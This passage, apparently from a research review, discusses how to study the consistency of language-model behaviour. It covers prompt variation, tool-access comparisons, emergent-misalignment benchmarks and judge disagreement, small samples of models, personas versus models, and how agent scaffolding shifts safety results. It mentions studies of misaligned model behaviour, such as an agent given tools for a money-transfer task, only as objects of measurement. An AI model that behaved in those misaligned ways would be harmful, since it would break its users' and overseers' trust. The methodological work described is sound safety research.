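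Each kind of situation needs several differently worded prompts, because a model may be reacting to one odd phrase, and repeating the same prompt a hundred times wouldn't reveal that. It also helps to change one feature at a time, as in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), which gives a model identical instructions with and without access to working tools. This comparison can isolate the effect of tools, but the study uses only one task, transferring money, so it can't establish a profile of how the model behaves across situations.

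*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the measured rate of emergent misalignment can change substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, each with a harmless version of the training data for comparison.

Researchers can add runs more easily than models. With eleven models, an observed correlation of .20 between two behaviours would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −.45 to .71. Researchers would need well over a hundred models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the one in the 1928 honesty tests, and many of the available models are closely related.

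### What counts as one individual?

These studies used very different things as the equivalent of a person: a trained network in the maze study, an instruction about character in Nagao and colleagues' study, and a combination of settings in Kocielnik and colleagues' study. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) made eleven versions of one model by training each further on different texts, such as legal or biomedical ones. The versions gave different answers to a Big Five questionnaire. They are closer to human individuals than eleven prompts would be, because each has its own training history.

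A person who plays a part still has a recognisable personality outside it, but it is less clear that a language model has a character behind its personas. A company can give the same model a cheerful persona in one product and a stern one in another, and both can be in use at the same time. We can count each persona as a separate person, or count the model as the person and the persona as part of its situation. The same data can count as evidence for broad traits or for if-then patterns, depending on this choice.

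Stability also means something different for a model than for a child at summer camp. By the sixth week, the child has had five weeks of new experience, while a model's second run usually starts from exactly the same network with no memory of the first. Close agreement between two runs is therefore much less impressive than a child's profile that recurs after a month. A fairer comparison would test the model again after further training.

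For safety decisions, the most useful thing to study is the system a company releases, including its standing instructions and tools. *Safety Under Scaffolding* cites an evaluation of 750 tasks in which how researchers built the agent affected safety more than which model they used. AutoGen's answers to the personality questionnaire also differed from those of the model inside it. If a company keeps the model but changes its instructions or tools, the old profile may therefore no longer apply.
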